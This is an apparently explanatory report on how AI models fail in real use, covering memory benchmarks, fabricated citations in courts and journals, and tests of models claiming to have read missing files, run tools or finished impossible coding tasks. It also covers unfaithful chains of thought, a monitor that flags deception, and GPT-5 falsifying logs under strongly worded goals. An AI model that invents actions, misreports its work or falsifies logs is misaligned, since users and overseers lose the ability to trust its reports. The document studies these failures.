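Chroma's study took its questions about past chats from LongMemEval (2024), a set of 500 questions about long chat histories. LongMemEval tests whether an assistant can find a stated fact, combine facts from several chats, work out when things happened, use the latest version of a fact that has changed, and decline to answer when the history does not contain the answer. Because a wrong final answer does not show where the memory failed, HaluMem (2025) separately tests which facts a system stores, whether it updates them correctly, and how it answers questions from them. If a user has moved from Paris to Lyon and the assistant still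 recommends restaurants in Paris, these separate tests can show whether the system failed to record the move, failed to replace the old address, or stored the correct address but did not use it.

*MultiChallenge Update*, by Gupta, Siegel and Ayestaran, describes a related test of whether, over a conversation, a model keeps following earlier instructions, uses details from previous turns, avoids contradicting itself and edits the right version of a text. The team revised about 54 tasks to make them less ambiguous, which shows that it can be hard to say what an earlier instruction requires many messages later.

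Summaries can help as well as harm. Laban and colleagues advise users to ask a chatbot to consolidate everything they have told it, then paste the result into a new chat. Their experiment supports this only when the summary is complete, because it used bulleted lists made from checked instructions, not a model's summary of a confused conversation. Users should therefore read the summary before relying on it.

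### What a solution would look like

Laban and colleagues set three conditions for a reliable model. Its aptitude should be about the same whether an instruction comes in one message or several, its unreliability over several messages should be below 15 points, and it should meet both conditions at the normal temperature. The models of 2025 fell far short, with an average unreliability of about 50 points.

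A model could meet these conditions by refusing to answer until it had asked about every possible detail. That might suit someone filling in a tax return but would annoy someone who wanted a quick recipe. A test should therefore also count how many messages people need to get a useful answer.

The test should also involve real people. Researchers could give participants a task to explain to a model in their own way, then put everything each participant said into a single message and send it to the same model in a new chat. If the original conversations ended in answers just as good, explaining a task gradually would no longer lead to worse answers.

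Longer conversations need a separate test. A user could state a rule at the start, such as travelling only at weekends, and then make requests at the 2nd, 50th and 200th messages that make the rule easy to break. Some of these requests should come after the software has summarised the earlier messages. A model that keeps track should follow the rule as reliably at the end as at the beginning, but stop following it if the user says at message 150 that she can now travel on Tuesdays.

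## Do models report truthfully on their own work?

Models sometimes make false statements about their own work. Suppose a user attaches a contract, the upload fails, and the chatbot replies that it has reviewed the contract and found a notice period of 30 days. The notice period may be right, since many contracts use 30 days, but the chatbot never reviewed the contract. Models also make false claims about searches they never ran, work they never finished and how they reached an answer. The user often can't check these claims, because the model's account is the only record she sees.

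### Questions about missing images

OpenAI tests for such claims by removing all the charts from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. A truthful model can only reply that there is no image. OpenAI classed 87% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 9% of gpt-5-thinking's. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) gives o3's rate as 86.7%.

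OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on tasks it could not complete, rewarding it for admitting this. Some of these tasks were questions with a missing image, so the missing-image test closely resembled the training. On AbstentionBench, the model recognised 53% of the unanswerable questions, a small improvement on o3's 44%. It may have learned to notice the particular gaps it had practised on, though false premises may also be harder to spot than missing images.

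The improvement did not last. The table combines the GPT-5 results with those in OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2. Lower rates are better.

| Model | Missing image | Broken browsing tools | Impossible coding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87% | 61% | 47% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 9% | 11% | 17% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 34% | 9% | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 89% or 54% | 9% | 26% |

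GPT-5.2's 89% is for questions with a strict output format, such as "Only output an integer", and its 54% is for questions with a looser one. The first two missing-image rates count responses that a grader classed as deceptive, while the last two count any attempt at an answer, so part of the rise from 9% to 34% may come from the change in counting.

OpenAI attributes GPT-5.2's result partly to the strict formats, which leave no room to mention a missing image. But GPT-5.1 attempted an answer 34% of the time under both strict and looser formats, so a strict format doesn't force a model to invent a number. GPT-5.2 also did 20 points worse than GPT-5.1 with the looser formats, which OpenAI's explanation does not cover.

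Programs that read a model's output commonly require a strict format. If a company has GPT-5.2 extract numbers from 1,000 charts and ten fail to load, about nine invented numbers could end up unmarked in its spreadsheet. Allowing "no image" as a valid output would at least give the model a truthful option.

These models all date from 2025, and their developer has since replaced them. *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for the 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, lists "dramatic reductions" in hallucinated inputs and in misleading claims about the model's own actions. The two companies use different tests, so their results do not show which company's models are more truthful about their inputs.

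In real use, file content can be missing in less obvious ways. A scanned PDF may contain no readable text, a link may lead to a login page, or the software may cut a document short. Hetzscholdt's essay, which names Claude as its author, points out that the software often gives the model no error message. The model then has to infer from the input that something is missing, which is fairly easy when the whole file is absent but much harder when only the last 20 pages are.

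### Invented actions

o3 also described actions it had no means of taking. Transluce, a nonprofit AI research organisation, found in 2025 that o3 often hallucinated when writing code. According to Futurism, a technology news site, o3 defended these outputs when users questioned them, and even claimed to use an external computer. OpenAI later acknowledged that o3 sometimes claimed actions it had not taken, said it had completed tasks it hadn't, and made up past experiences.

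Imitation could explain some of this. Programmers often write online, usually truthfully, that they ran some code on their laptop and got a certain result. A model trained on such text may write the same sentence even though it has no laptop. Similarly, a model that processed some reports in half a minute might write that it spent the weekend reading them. Strategic deception is an unlikely explanation because the false claim brings no advantage, since most users would prefer the half minute.

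Reinforcement learning could explain other cases, since OpenAI suggests it can teach models to trick fallible graders. If a grader cannot tell whether the code ran, it may score a confident report of the result higher than an admission that the model ran nothing.

The model may also lack a record of what it did. If the software discards the chain of thought after each reply, a model that is later asked how it got a number can only construct a plausible account. That would fit the way o3 defended its fabrications when questioned. Researchers could test this explanation by restoring the earlier chain of thought and asking again. They could test the role of rewards by checking whether false claims became more common across versions of the model saved during reinforcement learning.

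Developers test research agents for invented actions by breaking the agents' tools. In OpenAI's version, the model has to browse the web to answer, but the browsing tool returns errors. The rate of invented actions fell from 61% for o3 to about 9% for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Unlike the improvement on missing images, this improvement lasted through 2025. An error message makes the failure explicit, which may make the truthful response easier to learn. However, the models in Yin and colleagues' *The Reasoning Trap* invented tools even when their instructions listed none.

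### Claims of finished work

OpenAI tests coding agents with tasks that contain an obstacle the agent cannot remove, such as a missing network connection or a job far too large to finish. It then measures how often the agent's report is deceptive. gpt-5-thinking did better than o3 on 10 of the 11 kinds of obstacle, but the rate of deceptive reports rose from 18% for GPT-5.1 to 26% for GPT-5.2.

OpenAI says that some of GPT-5.2's failures came from tasks that did not match the code the agent had to work on. The model tended to write the entire program from scratch, which OpenAI calls "arguably benign" because the model tried to do what the user asked. This is reasonable if the model explained that it had written a new program. If the user believed from the report that her existing program now worked, the report misled her, even though the model had tried to do what she asked.

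According to Hetzscholdt's essay, GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, lied about completing an impossible coding task in 29% of samples in an outside test. The essay is a weak source for this figure because it names an AI model as its author, so the figure needs checking against the original test report.

Impossible tasks test what a model does when it cannot succeed, but most real tasks are possible. OpenAI therefore replayed its own staff's coding sessions for the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). It cut each session off at a fixed point and had GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 continue from there. A simulator supplied the tool responses, so the models could not affect any real system. When another language model was asked to pick out the original session, it chose correctly only 52.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

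A monitoring model then rated the end of each session for misbehaviour from 0 to 4. GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more than its predecessor in several categories, including acting as though existing work was its own. Nearly all the misbehaviour was minor. Both models reached level 3 in 0.01% of cases, and neither reached level 4.

In September 2026 OpenAI reported a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. These flags cover many kinds of misbehaviour, so they don't show how much false claims of completion fell, if at all. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists an addendum for a newer model, GPT-6.1 Terra.

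Deception rates for ordinary ChatGPT use have a similar problem. OpenAI used a second model to read the chains of thought and flagged 4.8% of o3's responses as deceptive, 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's, 7.7% of GPT-5.1's and 1.6% of GPT-5.2's. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) includes asking for unnecessary confirmation among the deceptive behaviours, and a model can do this without saying anything false.

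The monitor's flags can also be wrong. On OpenAI's validation set, 81% of the conversations it flagged were deceptive, and it flagged 84% of the deceptive ones. The 81% would be lower wherever deception is rarer than in that set. If 1% of gpt-5-thinking's real responses were deceptive and the monitor flagged 84% of them, then of the 2.1% of responses flagged, about 0.8 points would be correct and the other 1.3 points would be false alarms.

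### Does the written reasoning show the real cause?

OpenAI's monitor depends on the chain of thought being informative. Yu and colleagues use the term "process faithfulness" for whether the displayed reasoning reflects what determined the answer. A model may have reached its answer for some other reason, even if every sentence in its chain of thought is true and the conclusion follows.

In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers added hints to questions and counted how often the model's written reasoning mentioned using them. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question about a treaty, but answers C when a note in the prompt gives C as the answer. If nothing else changed, the note probably caused the switch. If the written reasoning supports C with the treaty's history and never mentions the note, it leaves out the likely cause of the answer.

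The admission rate is the share of switched answers for which the chain of thought mentions the hint. Suppose a model switches 200 answers after seeing a hint and mentions the hint in 60 of those cases, so its admission rate is 30%. Some of those answers would have changed without the hint. If that was true of 40, and the model mentioned the hint in none of them, the rate among answers the hint actually changed would be 60 out of 160, or about 38%.

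A low rate would mean that a factor's absence from the chain of thought is poor evidence that it had no effect. For example, a bank that uses a model to assess loans cannot rule out that the applicant's postcode affected the result just because the chain of thought never mentions it. But a hint gives the model the answer directly, so the model doesn't need to write out any steps. In a long calculation, the model may need the written steps to reach the answer, in which case they are more likely to be part of what causes it.

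A model's reasoning can understate or overstate the effect of a hint on its answer. In an April 2026 addition to the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI described tests of both kinds. In some, the model wrote in its reasoning that it should not use a hint, but wrong answers still became more likely. In others, it seemed to use a hint that had no visible effect on the answer.

Yu and colleagues conclude that researchers have to intervene to establish that a model's reasoning caused its answer, because agreement between the two is not enough. In the snowball problem, the boy gains 12 snowballs an hour and needs 60, which takes five hours. Researchers could change the 12 in the model's reasoning to 15 and let it continue. If it now answered four hours, it would be using that step. If it still answered five, it might have worked out the answer some other way, or noticed the altered number and corrected it.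 Users can't run such a test, and many products show only a summary of the reasoning, which may omit the step that determined the answer.

Whether models really reason is still debated. In *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Quanta Magazine, July 2026), John Pavlus contrasts findings by Apple researchers with models' later successes. The researchers called the models' reasoning an "illusion of thinking" and reported that accuracy collapsed under surprisingly simple conditions. Models have since won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in May 2026 an OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in one attempt.

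These successes are good evidence that the written steps help the model reach its answer, but they don't show that every step contributed. This hardly matters for a mathematical proof, because a reader can check it without knowing how the model produced it. It matters much more when a model gives reasons for rejecting a job applicant, because the employer wants to know what caused the rejection.

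### Error or deception?

Halstead and Westover argue that some false reports are deliberate. In one example, they asked o3-mini for the output of a piece of code and insisted that it carry out the algorithm exactly as written. They say that when a model without visible reasoning falsely claims to have done a task, it is often impossible to tell whether the cause is hallucination, flattery or deception. They argue that a reasoning model's chain of thought frequently reveals an intention to deceive.

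If a model writes that it cannot run the code and will give a plausible number instead, it had the relevant information when it answered, which rules out simple ignorance. This is weaker evidence of intent, because the written reasoning may not have caused the answer. Hetzscholdt's essay argues, by contrast, that a model that summarises a file it never received is not lying, because it has no belief about the file.

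Yu and colleagues say that researchers who explain a model's behaviour as strategic need to test what information the model had and how its behaviour changes with incentives. When a prompt refers to a chart that is missing, researchers could first ask the model whether the prompt contains an image. If it correctly answered "no" 99% of the time but still answered most questions about the chart, not knowing that the image was missing could explain very few of its false answers.

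In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 falsified logs in 3.4% of cases when its instructions gave it a weakly worded goal and in 21% when the goal was strongly worded, along the lines of "Your only goal is X; nothing else matters". Random slips should not become six times as common because the goal sounds more important, so the falsification seems to serve the goal. But the strong wording also told the model to disregard everything else, including honesty, so part of the increase may be obedience.

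GPT-5.2's answers about missing images may be a similar case. If the model detected that the chart was missing but gave a number because the user had demanded an integer, it put the required format ahead of the truth, which is neither an innocent error nor an attempt to mislead.

Evidence from inside the models could help distinguish concealment from honest mistakes. According to *Section 4a*, Anthropic found internal representations of concealment and rule-breaking active while Mythos Preview was doing something it should not, even when its written reasoning gave no sign of them. This is a reason not to treat an innocent-looking chain of thought as proof of an honest mistake. However, a representation of concealment could also be active when a model merely recognises concealment, as it might when reading a detective story. If suppressing the representation made false reports rarer, that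 would be stronger evidence that it helped to cause them.

When a model answers as if it had read a missing file, the remedy depends on whether it detected that the file was missing. If it didn't, an error message should fix most of the problem, but if it did and answered anyway, it needs different training. In either case, the software can keep its own record of which files arrived, which commands ran and what they returned, and show it beside the model's report. A user could then check the record when a model claims that all the tests passed. The record cannot confirm the model's account of why it chose an answer.

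## Do test scores predict errors in real use?

Developers report that their new models make fewer errors, and Queen and Zou's retest of 50 findings largely supports this. Over the same period, judges have dealt with many more filings that cite invented cases, and journals have printed more invented references. These trends are compatible because a test measures how often a model errs on a fixed set of questions, while the number of incidents also depends on how many people use models, which models they use, what they ask and whether they check the answers.

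### Fewer errors per answer, more errors in total

The total number of errors can rise even when the error rate falls, because people may ask more questions. Suppose people ask a model a million questions in a year and it gets 8% wrong, which is 80,000 errors. If two years later a better model gets only 2% wrong but people ask it ten million questions a year, it makes 200,000 errors.

Some people also keep using older models, because they are free or because nobody has updated the software that contains them. If a fifth of the ten million questions still go to the old model, the old and new models make 160,000 errors each. The total is then four times what it was at the start, and half of the errors come from a model that developers no longer test.

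An error usually does harm only if the user misses it, and people may check less when a model is usually right. If users caught half of the original 80,000 errors but only a quarter of the later 200,000, the number they missed would rise from 40,000 to 150,000.

Hard questions also make up a far larger share of tests than of ordinary use, since easy questions don't show which model is better. Suppose hard questions are 2% of what people ask, and a new model halves its error rate on them from 40% to 20% while still getting 1% of the rest wrong. On a test made up of hard questions, errors halve. In ordinary use, the error rate falls by less than a quarter, from 1.78% to 1.38%. A hard test can therefore exaggerate both how often a model errs and how much it has improved.

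### Invented cases in court

In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited at least six decisions invented by ChatGPT. When the court questioned the decisions, the lawyers submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. Damien Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists this case, *Mata v. Avianca*, with similar cases from courts around the world. On 10 October 2026 it held 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to the legal data vendor Vaquill.

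For a case to enter the database, someone must file invented material and the other side or the judge must notice it. The court must then discuss the use of AI in more than a passing reference, and find or imply that a party relied on hallucinated content. Charlotin also includes some decisions in which AI use was only alleged, which he calls a judgement call. Finally, he or someone who writes to him must find the decision.

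An entry doesn't always mean a punishment. Vaquill counted 587 US entries that involved lawyers, and only 116 of them recorded a professional sanction. Another 885 involved people who represented themselves.

The database gives no error rate because nobody knows how many filings people have written with AI. That number has almost certainly grown. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in over a third of the complaints its researchers examined from Santa Clara County, California, in 2026, up from almost none in 2022. The exact share is uncertain, because one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. If the share of filings written with AI rose from one in a hundred to one in three, there would be about 33 times as many. The number of invented cases could then rise even if each of these filings had become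 much less likely to contain one.

The total is also cumulative, so it would keep growing even if new cases were becoming less frequent. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported a total of 712 at the end of December 2025, and Charlotin's page listed 1,455 on 17 May 2026. The database grew by about five cases a day from December to May, and again from May to October.

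Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) described the problem as accelerating, because the database had 574 US cases from the first half of 2026, compared with 526 from all of 2025. However, *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports that the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. The fall could be due to better models, more careful lawyers, or judges who no longer think the matter worth writing about. Some of it may also disappear as researchers find more decisions from those months.

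The database also cannot show whether newer models invent fewer cases. Most of the US entries involving lawyers list the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". Where Vaquill found a named tool, ChatGPT was the most common, with about 57 entries, but OpenAI has used that name for many different models since 2022.

Matthew Lee, a barrister, reports in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) that he reached his hundredth British entry in October. He writes that he was wrong to expect, when he began in February 2025, that better technology would have largely solved the problem by now. His count shows that the problem persists in the courts, but it doesn't show that the technology hasn't improved. Lee himself warns that although people without lawyers account for 64% of his entries, this does not establish that they make such errors more often than lawyers do.

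Court records probably over-represent the errors that are easiest to notice. Legal Reader cites an analysis of 3,609 errors in which 53% were invented cases, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. A judge can discover that a case is invented by looking it up, but has to read a real case to see that a lawyer has misdescribed it. When Fan and colleagues tested models with web search on research questions, claims that misused a real source far outnumbered those with a bad reference. If legal research is similar, courts are missing many misdescriptions.

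### Invented references in published papers

Researchers can count errors in scholarship more thoroughly, because they can check every reference in a paper, including those nobody has complained about. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched scholarly databases for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. A real title can be missing because it is misspelled or belongs to an obscure report, so the team took the share of missing titles before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the excess as invented. If 1.0% of titles had been missing before and 1.4% were missing now, the estimated share of invented references would be 0.4%.

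The table shows the results for August 2025 in three collections of preprints (papers posted before peer review) and one collection of journal articles.

| Collection | Main subjects | Estimated share invented | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Mathematics, physics, computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law | 1.91% | 767 |
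| PubMed Central | Medicine and biology (journal articles) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trends continued to December, the four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, and Zhao and colleagues saw no sign of it levelling off, even though models were improving. Most affected papers had only a few untraceable references among many real ones, which is consistent with authors accepting a model's suggestions without checking each one. Fields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more invented references.

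Maxim Topaz and his colleagues at Columbia University published a second large audit in *The Lancet*. They found at least one fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 biomedical papers from 2023. For 2025 the figure was one paper in 458, and over the first seven weeks of 2026 it reached one in 277 (CIDRAP, *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, 2026).

Both audits show that fabricated references are becoming more common, but they differ on how common. Topaz's team, in the *Lancet*, found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025. It verified about 39 references per paper, so roughly 0.013% of the references it checked were fabricated, about a twentieth of Zhao and colleagues' figure for PubMed Central. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) notes that Topaz's team verified only references with a DOI or a PubMed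 number, the standard identifiers for papers. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so the team probably never checked most of the fakes. Zhao and colleagues' higher figure is an estimate for a whole collection, and some of the excess could have causes other than AI.

Some fabricated references may not come from language models. Topaz's team also mentions deliberate misconduct and paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts. In one surgical journal, 11 papers with the same two core co-authors contained 15 fabricated references in total.

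Conference papers show the same rise. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent meeting. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that verified fake references at a computing education conference rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026. One of these gave a real paper's title and venue but the wrong authors. Zhao and colleagues would have missed it, because they looked only for titles that don't exist.

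These audits concern older models than GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Queen and Zou found rarely invent a reference, so both findings can be right. According to the *Lancet* team, a paper typically takes 100 to 200 days from submission to publication. A paper published in mid-February 2026 was therefore probably submitted between late July and early November 2025, and its authors may have collected the references earlier. If the models of September 2026 invent far fewer references, the improvement will mostly appear in journals in 2027.

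Fabricated references were still a problem in models from late 2025. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* tested models on questions about a skin condition. Between 18.2% and 50.0% of ChatGPT-5.2's references were fabricated, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, concludes that dedicated academic search tools almost never invent a reference, though they may still cite a real paper for something it doesn't support.

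The rate of invented references in published papers depends on the share of references that authors take from a model, the share of those that the model invents, and the share of the invented references that nobody removes. A rate of 0.4% could mean that authors take 2% of their references from a model that invents 40% of them, and miss half the fakes. It could also mean that they take 8% from a model that invents 5%, and miss all the fakes. The second model invents references at one-eighth the rate of the first, but an audit of published papers would give the same result.

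Fake references can also spread without a model. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of references to nonexistent papers that Google Scholar already lists because other papers cite them. An author who copies one from an earlier paper adds to the count even if she has never used a chatbot, so the published rate could stay high for some time after models stop inventing references.

### Questions about health and money

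In April 2026 *BMJ Open* published an audit of health answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. The researchers asked each chatbot ten questions on each of five subjects: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts in each subject rated the answers. They judged 49.6% of the 250 answers problematic, including about 30% that were "somewhat" problematic and nearly 20% that were "highly" problematic.

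One report of the audit was headlined *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing*, but an answer can be problematic without being wrong, for example if it leaves out a warning. The publisher, BMJ Group, used the experts' categories in its own headline, *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026). The ranking of the chatbots means little, because the experts flagged 58% of Grok's answers and 52% of ChatGPT's, a difference of three answers out of 50.

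According to Patient Safety Learning's *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026), the researchers also designed the questions to push the models towards misinformation or harmful advice. Such questions are useful for finding weaknesses, but they don't show how often people get bad answers to the questions they normally ask. In another study, cited in the rosacea comparison, four chatbots answered patients' requests for medical advice. The share of problematic answers ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama, and between 5% and 13% were unsafe. The chatbots and grading also differed between the two studies, so the choice of questions may explain only part of the gap in results.

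The bigger difficulty is that the researchers questioned the chatbots in February 2025, but the headlines appeared between April and June 2026, 14 to 16 months later. OpenAI had released GPT-5 and several successors in the meantime. If the share of problematic answers had halved every year, the reported figure would have been more than twice the true one when it was published, though it would still have been right if chatbots hadn't improved at all. Putting the same 250 questions to current chatbots would show which is closer to the truth. Until someone does that, anyone quoting the result should give the date of the test.

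The researchers tested free versions, and they defend this choice by saying that many people use them. This is a good answer to the objection that a paid model would have done better. Most people who ask chatbots about health are not experts and can't be expected to know which model is the most reliable. But delay is still a problem, because free versions change too, as ChatGPT's did between Cicek's two tests.

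In September 2026 a report on financial questions gave a failure rate of 57%. Comparing this with the health figure can't show whether chatbots are worse at money than at health, because the two figures come from different questions and standards. A chatbot that quotes last year's tax allowance fails by a strict standard, but the mistake may lead one user to underpay her tax and have no effect on another. The 57% would estimate the failure rate in ordinary use only if the questions were a fair sample of what people ask about money.

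### How often people check

Evidence from scholarship suggests that many people don't check, even when searching for a title would take a few seconds and their reputation depends on it. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) describes 100 invented references in 53 papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2025. The papers' authors had missed or ignored them, and so had the three to five expert reviewers who read each paper.

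Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints with untraceable references through to journal publication. They estimate that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. They also estimate that 78.8% of invented references in papers submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists. Careless referencing is older than chatbots, though, and the *Lancet* team cites reviews that found errors in about a quarter of the references in medical journals.

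Experience seems to help authors avoid invented references. In the arXiv papers with invented references, the last-named author had on average 62.1% fewer earlier publications than authors on comparable papers. Papers by larger teams also had fewer invented references. Someone who knows a field well may notice an unfamiliar paper attributed to a colleague, and a larger team has more people who might notice.

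All these figures describe errors left in the finished text, so they can't show what share of answers users check. If authors receive 1,000 invented references from chatbots and 150 reach a preprint, they have caught 85%. If they receive 200 and 150 reach a preprint, they have caught 25%. An audit of the preprints would find 150 in both cases. Measuring how often people check would require watching them use a chatbot, or comparing its answers with the text they submitted.

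Outside scholarship and law, answers are often harder to check. A patient who asks whether two medicines are safe together has no reviewer or opposing lawyer to challenge the answer. If the answer is wrong and she follows it, the error may never be counted.

### The missing measurement

No independent organisation publishes an error rate for a representative sample of what people ask chatbots. OpenAI's tests on ordinary ChatGPT prompts come closest but are not independent. The public broadcasters' audit of news answers was independent, but journalists wrote the questions.

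An outside body could fill this gap by sampling conversations at random from several companies' products, including the free versions and any older models still in service. It would remove personal details, and specialists would check the answers and record how serious each error was. A sample of about 6,700 answers in each period would usually be enough to detect a fall in the error rate from 5% to 4%. Multiplying the error rate by the total number of answers the products gave would show whether the number of errors was rising. The body could also run a short survey of the same users to find out whether they had checked the answer and what they did with it.

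Privacy is the main obstacle. If the body used only conversations that people had agreed to share, it would probably see too few questions about illness, debt or legal trouble, where errors matter most. If the companies published how common each subject is, the body could partly correct for this by giving the under-represented subjects more weight.

Researchers could use the same sample to check whether test scores predict errors in real use. People take different questions to different models, so the researchers would have to ask every model the sampled questions and have the same specialists grade the answers. They could then compare each model's error rate with its score on a benchmark such as AA-Omniscience. If the models with the best scores also made the fewest errors on these questions, the benchmark would be a reasonable guide for choosing a model. The total number of errors would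 still depend on how many people used the model and how carefully they checked its answers.
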